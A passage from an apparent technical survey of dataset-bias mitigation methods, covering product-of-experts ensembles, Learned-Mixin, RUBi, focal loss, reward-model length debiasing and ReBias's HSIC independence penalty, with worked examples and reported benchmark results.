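$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.75}{0.85 \times 0.75 + 0.15 \times 0.25} \approx 94.4\%.$$

In the pooled data, shape and colour indicate the same label in 1,350 images, and that label is correct in 1,275 of them (also 94.4%). So when the biased model uses only colour, the debiased model fits the data best by using only shape, and would fit worse if it also used colour. The result would be the same in World B, where shape is the wrong feature to keep.

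### A learned weight for the biased model

The independence assumption is often too strong. Some other part of the input may reveal when the cue is unreliable, and the debiased model can then learn to work against the biased one. Clark and colleagues' second method, Learned-Mixin, lets the strength of the biased model vary from example to example:

$$\hat{p}_i = \text{softmax}(\log p_i + g(x_i) \log b_i), \qquad g(x_i) = \text{softplus}(w \cdot h_i).$$

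Here $h_i$ is the last hidden layer of the debiased model, $w$ is a vector learned with the other parameters, and $\text{softplus}(u) = \log(1 + e^u)$ keeps the weight positive, so that the ensemble cannot reverse the biased model's ranking of the classes. A weight of 1 gives the plain product, and a weight of 0 gives ordinary training. With a biased output of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), a weight of 0.5 lowers the top probability to 0.68 and a weight of 2 raises it to 0.99.

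The debiased model can still learn the bias itself and set $g$ to zero, and Clark and colleagues found that this does happen. To prevent it, Learned-Mixin+H adds the term $R = \lambda H(\text{softmax}(g(x_i) \log b_i))$ to the loss, where $H$ is entropy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the entropy is 1.10 at $g = 0$, 0.39 at $g = 1$ and 0.04 at $g = 2$, so the penalty falls as the biased model's role grows.

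To see how the methods behave when the bias is fully under control, Clark and colleagues planted one in MultiNLI. They added a token to the start of each hypothesis and gave the biased model only that token:

- In Indicator, the token names the correct class 80% of the time.
- In Excluder, it names the correct class only 3% of the time, so it usually rules one class out.
- In Dependent, a second token at the end of the hypothesis shows whether the first is informative. In 80% of examples the end token is "0" and the first token is right 90% of the time. In the rest the end token is "1" and the first token is random.

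The test sets randomise the planted tokens. The comparison includes a reweighting baseline, which weights each training example by $1 - b_{iy}$ and uses no ensemble.

| Test accuracy (%) | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned-Mixin | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
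| Learned-Mixin+H | 76.8 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| Training on randomised tokens | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

Reweighting fails on Excluder because the weights differ too little. The biased model gives about 3% to the class that the token names and about 48.5% to each of the others. In 97% of examples, the correct class is one of those others and the weight is about 0.52. The remaining 3% of examples get a weight of 0.97, which raises their share of the total weight to only about 5.5%, compared with 33% in balanced data. The product uses the biased model's whole distribution, not just the probability of the correct class, so it can account for one class being unlikely.

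On Dependent, the plain product overcorrects. The biased model does not receive the end token, so it favours the class named by the first token even when that token is random. The debiased model does receive the end token, and it offsets the error by lowering its own probability for the named class. It still does this at test time, after the biased model has been removed. When the first token was random, Clark and colleagues measured an average probability of 22.5% for the named class, where an unbiased model would give 33%. Offsetting the error completely would have required about 6%, since the first token is right about 79% of the time overall. Learned-Mixin avoided the problem by setting $g$ to almost exactly zero when the first token was random and to about 1.9 otherwise. With random first tokens, it gave the named class 34.5%.

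### Residuals, masks and focal loss

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, derived the same product by training a second model to correct the biased model's errors. Their method, DRiFt, adds the two models' scores, which with cross-entropy loss is the same as multiplying their probabilities. They also show that the second model learns nothing from an example if the biased model is certain and correct, because the gradient is zero, and that it trains as usual if the biased model's output is uniform.

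A biased model that is too accurate can harm the main model. One biased model adds up the word vectors of each sentence, ignoring word order, and reaches 81.2% on SNLI, a large inference dataset. A simple attention model that also ignores word order fell from 85.3% to 62.6% on the ordinary SNLI test set when trained with this biased model. BERT fell only from 90.8% to 84.7%, probably because it could still learn more from the sentences than the individual words, which the biased model had already covered.

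RUBi, from Cadene and colleagues, trains both models at once and multiplies scores instead of probabilities. A question-only branch outputs a mask, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, and multiplies the debiased model's raw scores by it before the softmax. In the paper's illustration, the mask favours "yellow" for a question about a banana. This lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06 if the banana is yellow and raises it from 0.69 to 1.20 if it is green.

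RUBi's mask lacks the product's clear justification. With three answers and a mask of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), raw scores of (3.4, 3.4, 3.4) and (3.2, 0, 0) both produce probabilities of about (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) after masking, but a model with the first scores is neutral and a model with the second has the full bias. The formula doesn't favour the neutral model, so the case for RUBi depends on experiments.

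Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, also train both models together, but with the ordinary product. They stop the biased model's own loss from changing any parameters that the two share, since otherwise the shared layers would learn the bias. Their second method, Debiased Focal Loss, drops the ensemble and scales the loss on each example:

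$$\ell_i = -(1 - b_{iy})^{\gamma} \log p_{iy}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this loss is the same as Clark and colleagues' reweighting baseline. The default is $\gamma = 2$, which gives an example a weight of 0.01 when the biased model assigns the correct class a probability of 90%, and 0.90 when it assigns 5%. The weight still depends only on that probability, so this loss would probably also struggle on a bias like Excluder.

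On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the biased model reads the claim but not the evidence. On a test set built so that the claim alone doesn't predict the label, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 66.3% with the product of experts and 64.0% with the focal loss, but only to 57.6% with RUBi's mask.

### Results on VQA-CP, HANS and Adversarial SQuAD

VQA-CP v2 rearranges an ordinary VQA dataset so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For questions starting "What sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. The only input to Clark and colleagues' biased model for this dataset is the question's type, which is one of 65. Their biased model for HANS is a linear classifier that uses five measures of word overlap and similarity. Adversarial SQuAD tests reading comprehension by adding to each passage a sentence that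 resembles the question but does not answer it. Their biased model for this dataset picks sentences that share distinctive words with the question.

| Training method | VQA-CP v2, accuracy (%) | HANS, BERT, accuracy (%) | Adversarial SQuAD, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.2 | 62.4 | 42.5 |
| Reweighting | 40.1 | 69.2 | 41.6 |
| Product of experts | 39.9 | 67.9 | 47.2 |
| Learned-Mixin | 48.7 | 64.0 | 42.3 |
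| Learned-Mixin+H | 52.1 | 66.2 | 51.8 |

(F1 measures the overlap in words between the predicted and the correct answer.)

Learned-Mixin+H has the largest gains, but Clark and colleagues chose its penalty strength using the test data, a problem discussed in a later section. Among the other methods, the best one varies by task: Learned-Mixin gains 9.5 points on VQA-CP, reweighting gains 6.8 on HANS, and the plain product gains 4.6 on Adversarial SQuAD, so someone with a new dataset would have had little basis for choosing among them.

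Learned-Mixin probably did well on VQA-CP because some questions are much easier to guess than others. Its weight $g$ had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the biased model's expected accuracy. On Adversarial SQuAD, it used the loophole described above, with an average $g$ of 0.13, and the entropy penalty raised this to 5.16. The gains came with worse performance on ordinary data. On the standard SQuAD development set, F1 fell from 80.6 to 78.6 with the product and to 75.9 with Learned-Mixin+H.

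RUBi raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 38.5% to 47.1% with Cadene and colleagues' own network. Almost all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 68.7%. Accuracy on counting questions rose from 12.8% to 20.3%, while accuracy on the rest, which include most questions about colours and objects, stayed at 43.2%. Resampling the training questions to balance the answers within each question type was enough alone to bring yes/no accuracy to 61.6% and overall accuracy to 42.1%. Much of RUBi's gain may therefore come from reducing a bias towards "yes" or "no", and less from better use of the image. RUBi lowered accuracy on the ordinary VQA v2 validation set by about two points.

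HANS results need more caution because they vary widely between training runs. He and colleagues found that training BERT alongside a hypothesis-only model raised F1 from 7.8 to 79.8 on word-overlap pairs whose correct answer is "not entailed", even though a hypothesis-only model cannot detect word overlap. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried much the same combination and saw overall HANS accuracy fall slightly, from 61.9% to 60.4%. The two training set-ups differed, but chance may also explain part of the disagreement. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) reports that ordinary BERT models trained with five random seeds averaged 38.9% accuracy on "not entailed" word-overlap pairs, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points.

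### The bias must be known in advance

All of these methods protect only against biases that someone has thought of. Training with Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' hypothesis-only model gained 1.7 points on sentence pairs that are hard to guess from the hypothesis, but did not help on HANS. Training with their overlap-based model gained 4.4 points on HANS but only 0.4 on the hard pairs. Multiplying in both biased models at once gained 6.2 points on HANS and 1.1 on the hard pairs, so the approach can handle several biases if someone lists them.

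The design of the biased model can also use details of the test set. On Adversarial SQuAD, the better of Clark and colleagues' biased models ignores pronouns and numbers, because the added sentences never repeat those from the question. Without this refinement, which depends on knowing how the test set was made, the gains are smaller, with an F1 of 44.4 instead of 47.2 for the product and 48.3 instead of 51.8 for Learned-Mixin+H.

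The approach can work with only a rough idea of where the bias lies. He et al. (2019) planted the correct label in the hypothesis of up to 90% of SNLI training examples. Their biased model read the whole hypothesis, as if they knew only that the bias was somewhere in that sentence. At 90%, ordinary training lost about 20 points of accuracy, while DRiFt lost at most about 5. But when the planted label was correct in every training example, both fell to chance. In that case the biased model predicts every training label perfectly, which leaves the debiased model nothing to learn from.

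*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) keeps these training objectives but replaces the hand-built biased model with a weak learner, so the bias doesn't have to be identified in advance. A section below covers this approach.

### Using the bias less while encoding it more

A debiased model could fail to encode a bias cue, or it could encode the cue but not use it in its predictions. Test accuracy does not distinguish these cases, so Mendelson and Belinkov examined the models' internal representations. They froze each trained model and fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's representation of a sentence pair whether the pair had a given bias feature, such as a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. They measured the probe's accuracy and also compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the probe's labels without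 the representation divided by the number needed with it. Higher compression means that the feature is easier to extract.

With ordinary training on MultiNLI, compression for word overlap was 3.2, and the model was right on 38.9% of the bias-conflicting overlap pairs in HANS. A product of experts with overlap features raised that accuracy to 65.3%, but it also raised compression to 4.0. Word overlap was easiest to extract, with a compression of 4.9, from a model trained with Debiased Focal Loss beside a very small network. That model's accuracy on the same pairs was 74.0%, among the best. Raising $\gamma$ to debias more strongly also made word overlap easier to extract.

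Robustness and extractability correlated positively in six of seven combinations of dataset and bias, though each correlation was calculated from only six to eight models. Two methods were exceptions on SNLI, improving robustness without making overlap easier to extract than in the ordinary model. The main pattern also appeared in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022), where every earlier debiasing method tested made several biases easier to extract than ordinary BERT training did. Only the paper's own method, which shapes the representation directly, made them harder to extract.

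This can happen because the ensemble loss penalizes only the debiased model's predictions, not its representations. On Dependent, a model had to detect the planted token to cancel the biased model's error. Mendelson and Belinkov also point out that the extra information need not be harmful, since a model has to notice negation words to handle them properly. Still, good accuracy on HANS is poor evidence that the bias has gone from the network, and a new output layer trained on the same representation and biased data might well pick it up again.

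### From classifiers to reward models

Much of the later work applies the idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers so that further training can favour the better ones. Reward models tend to prefer long answers. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a product of experts with a main model of 7 billion parameters and a biased model of 560 million. They gave the small model a higher learning rate and added random noise to its inputs, which obscures an answer's meaning but not its length. After training, they used only the large model to compute rewards, which depended less on length than those of an ordinary reward model.

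The earlier objection also applies to debiasing methods for reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that these methods generally handle a single bias, which researchers have to identify first. *BiasReducer* (2026) tries to relax this limitation by learning which superficial attributes a reward model is sensitive to and choosing the relevant corrections for each new dataset.

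In *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also use a biased model, but they use it to set part of the main model's reward. The main model is a small one that answers questions about videos, including what would happen if some object were missing. In 74% of these missing-object questions in the training data, removing the object makes no difference, so a description of the original video is enough to answer them. They train the biased model on only those questions, then reward the main model both for correct answers and for giving outputs a different probability from the biased model's. With 1,000 training samples, accuracy on the dataset was 79.1%, 14.2 points above standard reinforcement learning. Unlike the product, this objective pushes the main model away from the biased one even on examples that the biased model gets right. The method also needs detailed records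 of every collision in the videos to find the shortcut questions.

The name "product of experts" is now used more loosely. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) uses it for a scheme that reduces an example's weight when a hypothesis-only model is confident, whether or not that model is correct. An output of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) therefore lowers the weight of a bias-conflicting example as much as that of a bias-aligned one, which defeats the purpose of the original gradient. Accuracy on SNLI barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, and agreement with the biased model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. The lower agreement is weak evidence of robustness, because even a perfect classifier would agree with the biased model whenever that model is right.

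A related method that takes less compute than DRiFt subtracts whatever a known cue predicts from the trained model's scores, without changing the model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tested this type of correction for length. Across all answers pooled, it cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, three of the four leading reward models then had a negative correlation that was stronger than the correlation before correction, similar to the overcorrection on Dependent.

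Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, show that the result of subtracting a cue's influence from a model's score depends on whether the cue is separate from quality. They gave a reward model pairs of programs, one short and correct, the other faulty but full of comments, and it scored the correct one higher in only 50.7% of pairs. Because comments do not affect whether a program works, subtracting the part of the score predictable from surface features reduced the effect of formatting and left the gap between correct and faulty code almost unchanged. In question answering and language inference, where an answer's overlap with the question may be a sign of relevance, the same subtraction helped on examples where surface features mislead. In every setting where it helped in this way, however, agreement with the correct labels over the whole dataset fell.

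## Making a classifier statistically independent of biased models: ReBias

The ensembles in the previous section need a biased model whose input is little more than the suspected cue, such as the hypothesis without the premise. This input is easy to create when the cue is a separate piece of text. It is harder to create for texture, because nobody can separate texture from the rest of a photograph or list every texture that might predict a label. Bahng and colleagues therefore restrict what the biased model can compute instead of what it receives. Their method, ReBias, trains a network that can detect texture but hardly any shape, and adds a penalty to the main network's loss when the outputs of the two networks are statistically dependent.

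### Model classes that capture a bias

For photographs, Bahng and colleagues use BagNet, a convolutional network in which each feature's receptive field, the part of the image that affects it, stays small up to the last layer. The network then averages these features over the whole image. For video, they use a 2D network, which processes each frame separately and so cannot detect motion.

In ReBias, a class of models $G$ is bias-characterising if it meets two conditions, where $B$ is the bias attribute and $S$ is the target attribute. The recall condition requires some $g \in G$ to satisfy $g(X) \approx p(B \mid X)$. If it fails, the penalty misses part of the bias. The precision condition requires every $g \in G$ to satisfy $g(X) \perp S \mid B$, meaning that $g(X)$ is independent of $S$ given $B$. Otherwise, the penalty discourages the main network from using part of the target attribute.

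Even a simple case meets the precision condition only approximately. In Bahng and colleagues' Biased MNIST, white digits appear on coloured backgrounds, and the biased model has a receptive field of one pixel. The model cannot detect strokes, but by averaging over pixels it can still measure how much of the image is white, and an 8 usually has more white pixels than a 1. Chakraborty and Das (2021) trained this model on its own in *RC2020 Report*, a reproduction study of ReBias. When colour matched the digit in at least 98% of training images, the model scored 10% on unbiased data, as a rule based only on colour would. It scored 12.7% when colour matched in 95% of training images and 15.5% when it matched in 85%. The model probably began to use the amount of white once colour became less reliable.

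### Measuring dependence with HSIC

Two models' outputs can be uncorrelated without being independent. For example, if $u$ is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and $v = u^2$, their correlation is zero even though $u$ determines $v$. ReBias uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which also detects such non-linear relations. HSIC compares images in pairs and measures whether pairs with similar outputs from one model also tend to have similar outputs from the other.

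A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two outputs. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel $k(u, u') = \exp(-\|u - u'\|^2 / \sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For two random variables $U$ and $V$ with kernels $k$ and $l$,

$$\text{HSIC}^{k,l}(U, V) = \left\| C^{k,l}_{UV} \right\|^2_{\text{HS}}.$$

Each kernel implicitly turns an output into a possibly infinite list of features. $C_{UV}$ holds the covariance of every feature of $U$ with every feature of $V$, and the squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm is the sum of their squares. With Gaussian kernels, HSIC is zero if and only if $U$ and $V$ are independent.

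To estimate HSIC from $n$ images, one puts the pairwise similarities of the two models' outputs into $n \times n$ matrices $K$ and $L$ and computes

$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}} = \frac{\text{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top.$$

The matrix $H$ centres the similarities so that every row and column averages to zero. The trace then multiplies the two centred matrices entry by entry and adds up the products.

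As an example, two models each receive four images: a red 3, a green 3, a red 7 and a green 7. The kernel is 1 if a model gives two images the same output and 0 otherwise. Centring turns each 1 into 1/2 and each 0 into −1/2. If both models output the colour, their matrices are identical, all 16 products of corresponding entries are 1/4, and the estimate is 4/9. If one model outputs the colour and the other the digit, eight products are 1/4 and eight are −1/4, so the estimate is 0.

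This estimator is too high on average for small samples. ReBias uses an unbiased version, which leaves out the comparison of each image with itself and needs at least four images. *HIDE and Seek* (2025), which applies HSIC to detecting false statements by language models, gives formulas for both estimators. On the four images, the unbiased version yields 2/3 when both models output colour and −1/3 when one outputs colour and the other outputs the digit. Negative values are normal because the estimates for independent outputs average zero over many random samples.

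### The minimax objective

Let $f$ be the debiased model, chosen from a broad class $F$, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the ordinary classification loss. The objective is

$$\min_{f \in F} \max_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f) - \mathcal{L}(g) + \lambda\, \text{HSIC}_1(f(X), g(X)),$$

where $\text{HSIC}_1$ is the unbiased estimate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training alternates between two updates on each batch of images:

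1. Keep $g$ fixed and adjust $f$ to lower $\mathcal{L}(f) + \lambda\, \text{HSIC}_1(f, g)$.
2. Keep $f$ fixed and adjust $g$ to lower $\mathcal{L}(g) - \lambda_g\, \text{HSIC}_1(f, g)$.

The biased model $g$ has to keep training because $f$ could be independent of one texture model and still use other textures. If $g$ relied on fur and never changed, $f$ could satisfy the penalty by relying on grass. The second update moves $g$ towards whatever texture $f$ currently uses, while the loss $\mathcal{L}(g)$ keeps $g$ useful for the task. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), which shares an author with the ReBias paper, describes the goal as an $f$ that no model in $G$ can imitate. Only $f$ is used at test time.

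Bahng and colleagues prove what independence requires in a simple case. Suppose $x$ follows a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and both models are linear, with $f(x) = a^\top x$ and $g(x) = b^\top x$. The covariance of their outputs is $a^\top \Sigma b$. Since the outputs are jointly normal, they are independent exactly when this covariance is zero, that is, when $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal with respect to $\Sigma$. If the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, independence makes $a$ and $b$ perpendicular, so $f$ ignores the direction that $g$ uses.

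In a biased dataset, however, the features are correlated. Suppose $x$ consists of a shape feature $s$ and a colour feature $c$, which each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.9, and let $g(x) = c$. The rule $f(x) = s$ ignores colour, but its covariance with $g$ is 0.9, so it fails the independence test. The rule $f(x) = s - 0.9c$ passes, although it gives colour a negative weight. If the correct label is the sign of $s$, the shape rule is always right on test data where shape and colour are unrelated, while the independent rule is right about 77% of the time. This error resembles the overcorrection that Clark and colleagues found with the product of experts.

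### Results on coloured digits

Biased MNIST assigns a background colour to each digit. An image gets its digit's colour with probability $\rho$ and one of the other nine colours otherwise. The unbiased test set has $\rho = 0.1$. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 60 conflict with the bias at $\rho = 0.999$ and about 600 at $\rho = 0.99$. The main network has the same four-layer design as the biased one but uses 7 × 7 filters instead of 1 × 1.

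The table gives unbiased accuracy from the original paper and from the reproduction. RUBi and Learned-Mixin are the ensemble methods from the previous section, adapted to images.

| Unbiased accuracy (%) | ρ = 0.999 | ρ = 0.997 | ρ = 0.995 | ρ = 0.990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original | 10.4 | 33.4 | 72.1 | 89.1 |
| Ordinary training, reproduction | 10.2 | 48.6 | 73.0 | 88.1 |
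| Learned-Mixin, original | 12.1 | 50.2 | 78.2 | 88.3 |
| RUBi, original | 13.7 | 43.0 | 90.4 | 93.6 |
| RUBi, reproduction | 10.4 | 35.5 | 65.8 | 84.4 |
| ReBias, original | 22.7 | 64.2 | 76.0 | 88.1 |
| ReBias, reproduction | 21.1 | 62.0 | 75.8 | 87.6 |

In the original results, ReBias did best at the two highest correlations, and its gain at 0.997 was 30.8 points. RUBi was well ahead at 0.995 and 0.990, and at 0.990 ReBias was slightly worse than ordinary training. Chakraborty and Das used the original code and confirmed the gains at high correlations. They also tested four lower values of $\rho$, from 0.98 to 0.85, and ordinary training beat ReBias at each by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

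Their summary states that the results agree with the original to within 1%. This is true for ReBias at the two lower correlations in the table, but not for all the other results. Ordinary training at a correlation of 0.997 scored 15 points higher than in the original, and RUBi at 0.995 scored almost 25 points lower, which put it behind ReBias. The versions of the ensemble methods also may not represent the originals well, because Cadene and colleagues designed RUBi for questions about images, and Chakraborty and Das report that the code for Learned-Mixin does not train an ensemble.

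ReBias's gain on Biased MNIST at 0.997 depends mostly on the baseline. Ordinary training originally scored 33.4%, with a standard error of 12.1 points. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) measured 66.1% for ordinary training and list ReBias at 65.8%. Across the three papers, ReBias stays between 62% and 66% while the baseline roughly doubles, so ReBias's lead shrinks from 30.8 points to 13.4 and then disappears. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the same 2026 paper lists ReBias at 22.3% against 22.0% for ordinary training at 99.5% alignment, and at 43.4% against 47.2% at 95%. The paper's own method, which switches off parts of an ordinarily trained network, reached 90.8% on Biased MNIST at 0.997, but it used bias labels.

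### Results on photographs and video

For photographs, Bahng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on nine ImageNet classes, with an 18-layer BagNet as the biased model. ReBias raised ordinary validation accuracy from 90.8% to 91.9%. ImageNet has no texture labels, so they built a proxy for unbiased accuracy. They passed each image through VGG16, another standard network, and computed a Gram matrix from the network's early layers. This matrix roughly describes texture because it records how strongly each pair of features occurs together in the image, regardless of position. They then grouped the images into nine clusters by their Gram matrices and averaged accuracy over the clusters, so that common textures would not dominate the score.

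By this measure, accuracy rose from 88.8% to 90.5%. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.7 points, so the gain is no larger than its uncertainty. Chakraborty and Das object that texture may still vary within a cluster and that the paper does not justify using nine clusters.

The ImageNet proxy seems to leave most of the useful texture information in place. The BagNet can detect little besides texture, so removing the link between texture and class should sharply lower its accuracy. But its accuracy fell only from 67.7% to 65.9%, slightly less than the ResNet's drop of 2.0 points, whereas the colour model on Biased MNIST fell from 100% to 10%. A high score on the proxy is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on shape.

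ReBias also improved accuracy on two test sets that do not depend on the clusters. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that ImageNet models tend to misclassify, and accuracy on it rose from 24.9% to 29.6%. ImageNet-C contains images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five strengths, and accuracy on it rose by about three points. Both test sets measure general robustness, so they don't show whether the gains came from relying less on texture.

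The reproduction failed on ImageNet. Chakraborty and Das had less memory, so they used batches of 16 images instead of 128, and the gradients of ReBias grew without limit after the first pass through the data. Adding up gradients over eight small batches did not help. HSIC compares pairs of images, and a batch of 128 contains 8,128 pairs, while eight batches of 16 contain 960. Bahng and colleagues confirmed to them that the method requires large batches. But the failure is poor evidence against the original result, because other parts of the reproduction went wrong too. The ordinary network scored 5.9% on ImageNet-A, compared with 24.9% in the original, and the BagNet trained alone scored 0% on the texture clusters.

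The video experiment uses a more convincing test set. Bahng and colleagues trained on Kinetics, where the scene and objects often reveal the action, and tested on Mimetics, where people mime actions without that context. An ordinary 3D network, which can detect motion, scored 54.5% on Kinetics and 18.9% on Mimetics. The 2D network scored 50.7% and 18.4%, so the ability to detect motion barely helped the ordinary 3D network on mimed actions. ReBias raised the 3D network's scores to 55.8% on Kinetics and 22.4% on Mimetics. The 3.5-point gain on Mimetics is small compared with the gap of more than 35 points between the ordinary 3D network's two scores.

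### The conflict between independence and accuracy

The example of $s - 0.9c$ illustrates a general difficulty. In biased training data the correct label and the bias usually agree, so an accurate classifier's outputs depend statistically on the bias even if the classifier ignores it. On Biased MNIST at $\rho = 0.99$, a classifier whose answers were independent of colour would name the digit associated with the background colour in only 10% of images. Even if it were right on all of the 1% of images where colour and digit disagree, its training accuracy could not exceed 11%.

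ReBias does not get anywhere near independence. It scored 100% on test images with the training set's bias, so at $\rho = 0.99$ its answers matched the background colour about 99% of the time. A simpler dataset helps to explain how the penalty can still be useful. Suppose there are two digits and two colours, all equally common, with 99% alignment and the same-or-different kernel from before. With unlimited data, the values are:

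| Rule | Training accuracy | HSIC with colour | HSIC with colour within each digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 99% | 0.2500 | 0.0004 |
| Shape | 100% | 0.2401 | 0 |
| Random guessing | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The penalty is slightly lower for shape than for colour, so a moderate $\lambda$ can make shape the option with the lower total loss. With a large $\lambda$, guessing has the lowest total loss because it removes the whole penalty. ReBias can therefore push a classifier mildly away from the biased model, but enforcing its stated goal of independence would reduce the classifier to guessing.

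### Conditional independence

*Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) proposes making the classifier's representation or output $R$ independent of the bias $B$ among images with the same label $L$. This condition is written $R \perp B \mid L$ and replaces the requirement that $R \perp B$. In the table above, the shape rule meets the new condition exactly, but the colour rule does not.

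They prove that, for linear relationships, a penalty on full dependence penalizes the best classifier, while a penalty on conditional dependence does not. Let $S$ be the target attribute, let the label be $L = \zeta S$, and let the bias in the training set be $B = \alpha S + \beta B^*$, where $B^*$ is independent of $S$. The best classifier outputs $L$. Its covariance with the bias is $\zeta \alpha \text{Var}(S)$, which is zero only if the dataset is unbiased, the target attribute never varies, or the label does not depend on it. Once the label is known, however, the classifier's output is constant, so it cannot depend on $B$.

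To turn the independence condition into a loss, ReBias replaces HSIC with $\text{tr}(G_R S_L G_B S_L)$. The matrices $G_R$, $G_B$ and $G_L$ are the centred similarity matrices for the output, the bias and the label. For $m$ images, $S_L = (I + G_L/m)^{-1}$, which shrinks the patterns of similarity that the label explains.

Reimers and colleagues compared the unconditional and conditional HSIC penalties on 600 small images of crosses and squares, in which every training cross was green and every training square violet. With shape as the label, average accuracy on unbiased data over 100 runs was 81.9% for ordinary training, 74.4% for unconditional HSIC and 84.6% for conditional HSIC. With colour as the label and shape as the bias, the scores were 79.1%, 59.0% and 86.8%, respectively. They chose hyperparameters on an unbiased validation set, which a designer with only biased data would not have.

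The gains were smaller on their photographs of cats and dogs. They varied the share of dogs with dark fur and kept the share of cats with light fur equal to it. In the eight mixtures where fur colour was related to the label but did not determine it, conditional HSIC always beat unconditional HSIC, by 2.6 points on average. It beat ordinary training by only 0.9 points on average, and did worse in one mixture. Most of its lead over unconditional HSIC therefore came from avoiding the damage that full independence does.

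The appropriate condition depends on how the data arose. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) studies classifiers whose output would stay the same if only an irrelevant property of the input changed. If the label causes the input, as when a reviewer's rating of a film shapes the text of the review, such a classifier satisfies conditional independence. Full independence applies in some cases where the input causes the label. For example, the text of a product review influences how many readers vote it helpful, and the type of product may affect both the votes and the tone of the review. Conditional independence is the better goal for Biased MNIST, because the writer has a digit in mind before drawing it, so the label causes the input.

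A classifier can meet either condition and still rely on the bias. If every 3 in a dataset is green and every 7 is red, a rule based only on colour gives one output for all the 3s and another for all the 7s. Because its output does not vary within a digit, it satisfies conditional independence. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows more generally that conditional independence implies nothing about how far a classifier's output would change if the irrelevant property changed.

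Reimers and colleagues also need a known bias and a numerical value of it for every image, an annotation that ReBias avoids. Applying the conditional penalty to the outputs of a ReBias-style biased model would require only class labels, but informative examples would be scarce. At $\rho = 0.997$, a batch of 256 images contains fewer than one bias-conflicting image on average, so most batches would provide no information about how the output varies with colour within a class. Reimers and colleagues warn that limited data harms tests of conditional dependence more than tests of full dependence.

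### Later uses

Biased MNIST has remained a common reference point for longer than ReBias itself. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), for example, uses it to study whether image generators amplify the biases in their training data. Researchers also still use HSIC penalties, often with a different source for the bias variable. *FairSplit* (2026) applies one to fair classification, and *CausalDisenSeg* (2026) uses one to separate the features it calls causal from those it calls biased in a system that outlines brain tumours in scans.

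Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025) present the recent method closest to ReBias in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*. They train a video transformer against a biased model with the same kind of minimax HSIC objective. One version of the biased model processes frames separately, like the original 2D network. The other has the same architecture as the main model but receives videos with shuffled frames or a single repeated frame. The second version defines the bias by corrupting the input, so the designer does not need an architecture that cannot detect motion.

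The measure of reliance on the background was accuracy on videos with the people removed, divided by accuracy on the original videos. On UCF101, a standard set of action videos, the version with damaged inputs lowered this ratio from 69.2% to 60.8%, while accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 91.3%. On Temporal-32, a set of actions that people find hard to recognise from shuffled frames, the ratio fell from 77.0% to 70.4%, but accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 74.5%.

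A lower HSIC did not reliably mean less reliance on the background. On Temporal-32, Kobayashi and colleagues' model with the lowest HSIC, 0.00027, had a background ratio of 73.5%, while a variant with more than twice that HSIC had a ratio of 66.5%. The two used different biased models, so their HSIC values are not strictly comparable.

The scale of the outputs can also distort HSIC. If a network shrinks all its outputs by the same factor, a Gaussian kernel of fixed width gives every pair of outputs a similarity near one, so HSIC approaches zero even though the dependence and the ranking of the classes are unchanged. ReBias used a fixed width on Biased MNIST, but on ImageNet it set the width from the typical size of the outputs, which counteracts the distortion.

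## Reweighting examples that a biased model fails on: Learning from Failure

ReBias requires the designer to build a network limited to the suspected bias. Nam and colleagues instead assumed that networks learn a harmful bias sooner than the target attribute. Their method, Learning from Failure (LfF), trains one network to exaggerate whatever it learns first, and trains a second network with extra weight on the examples that the first gets wrong. The designer does not have to specify whether the bias is a colour, a texture or a background.

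### Harmful and harmless biases

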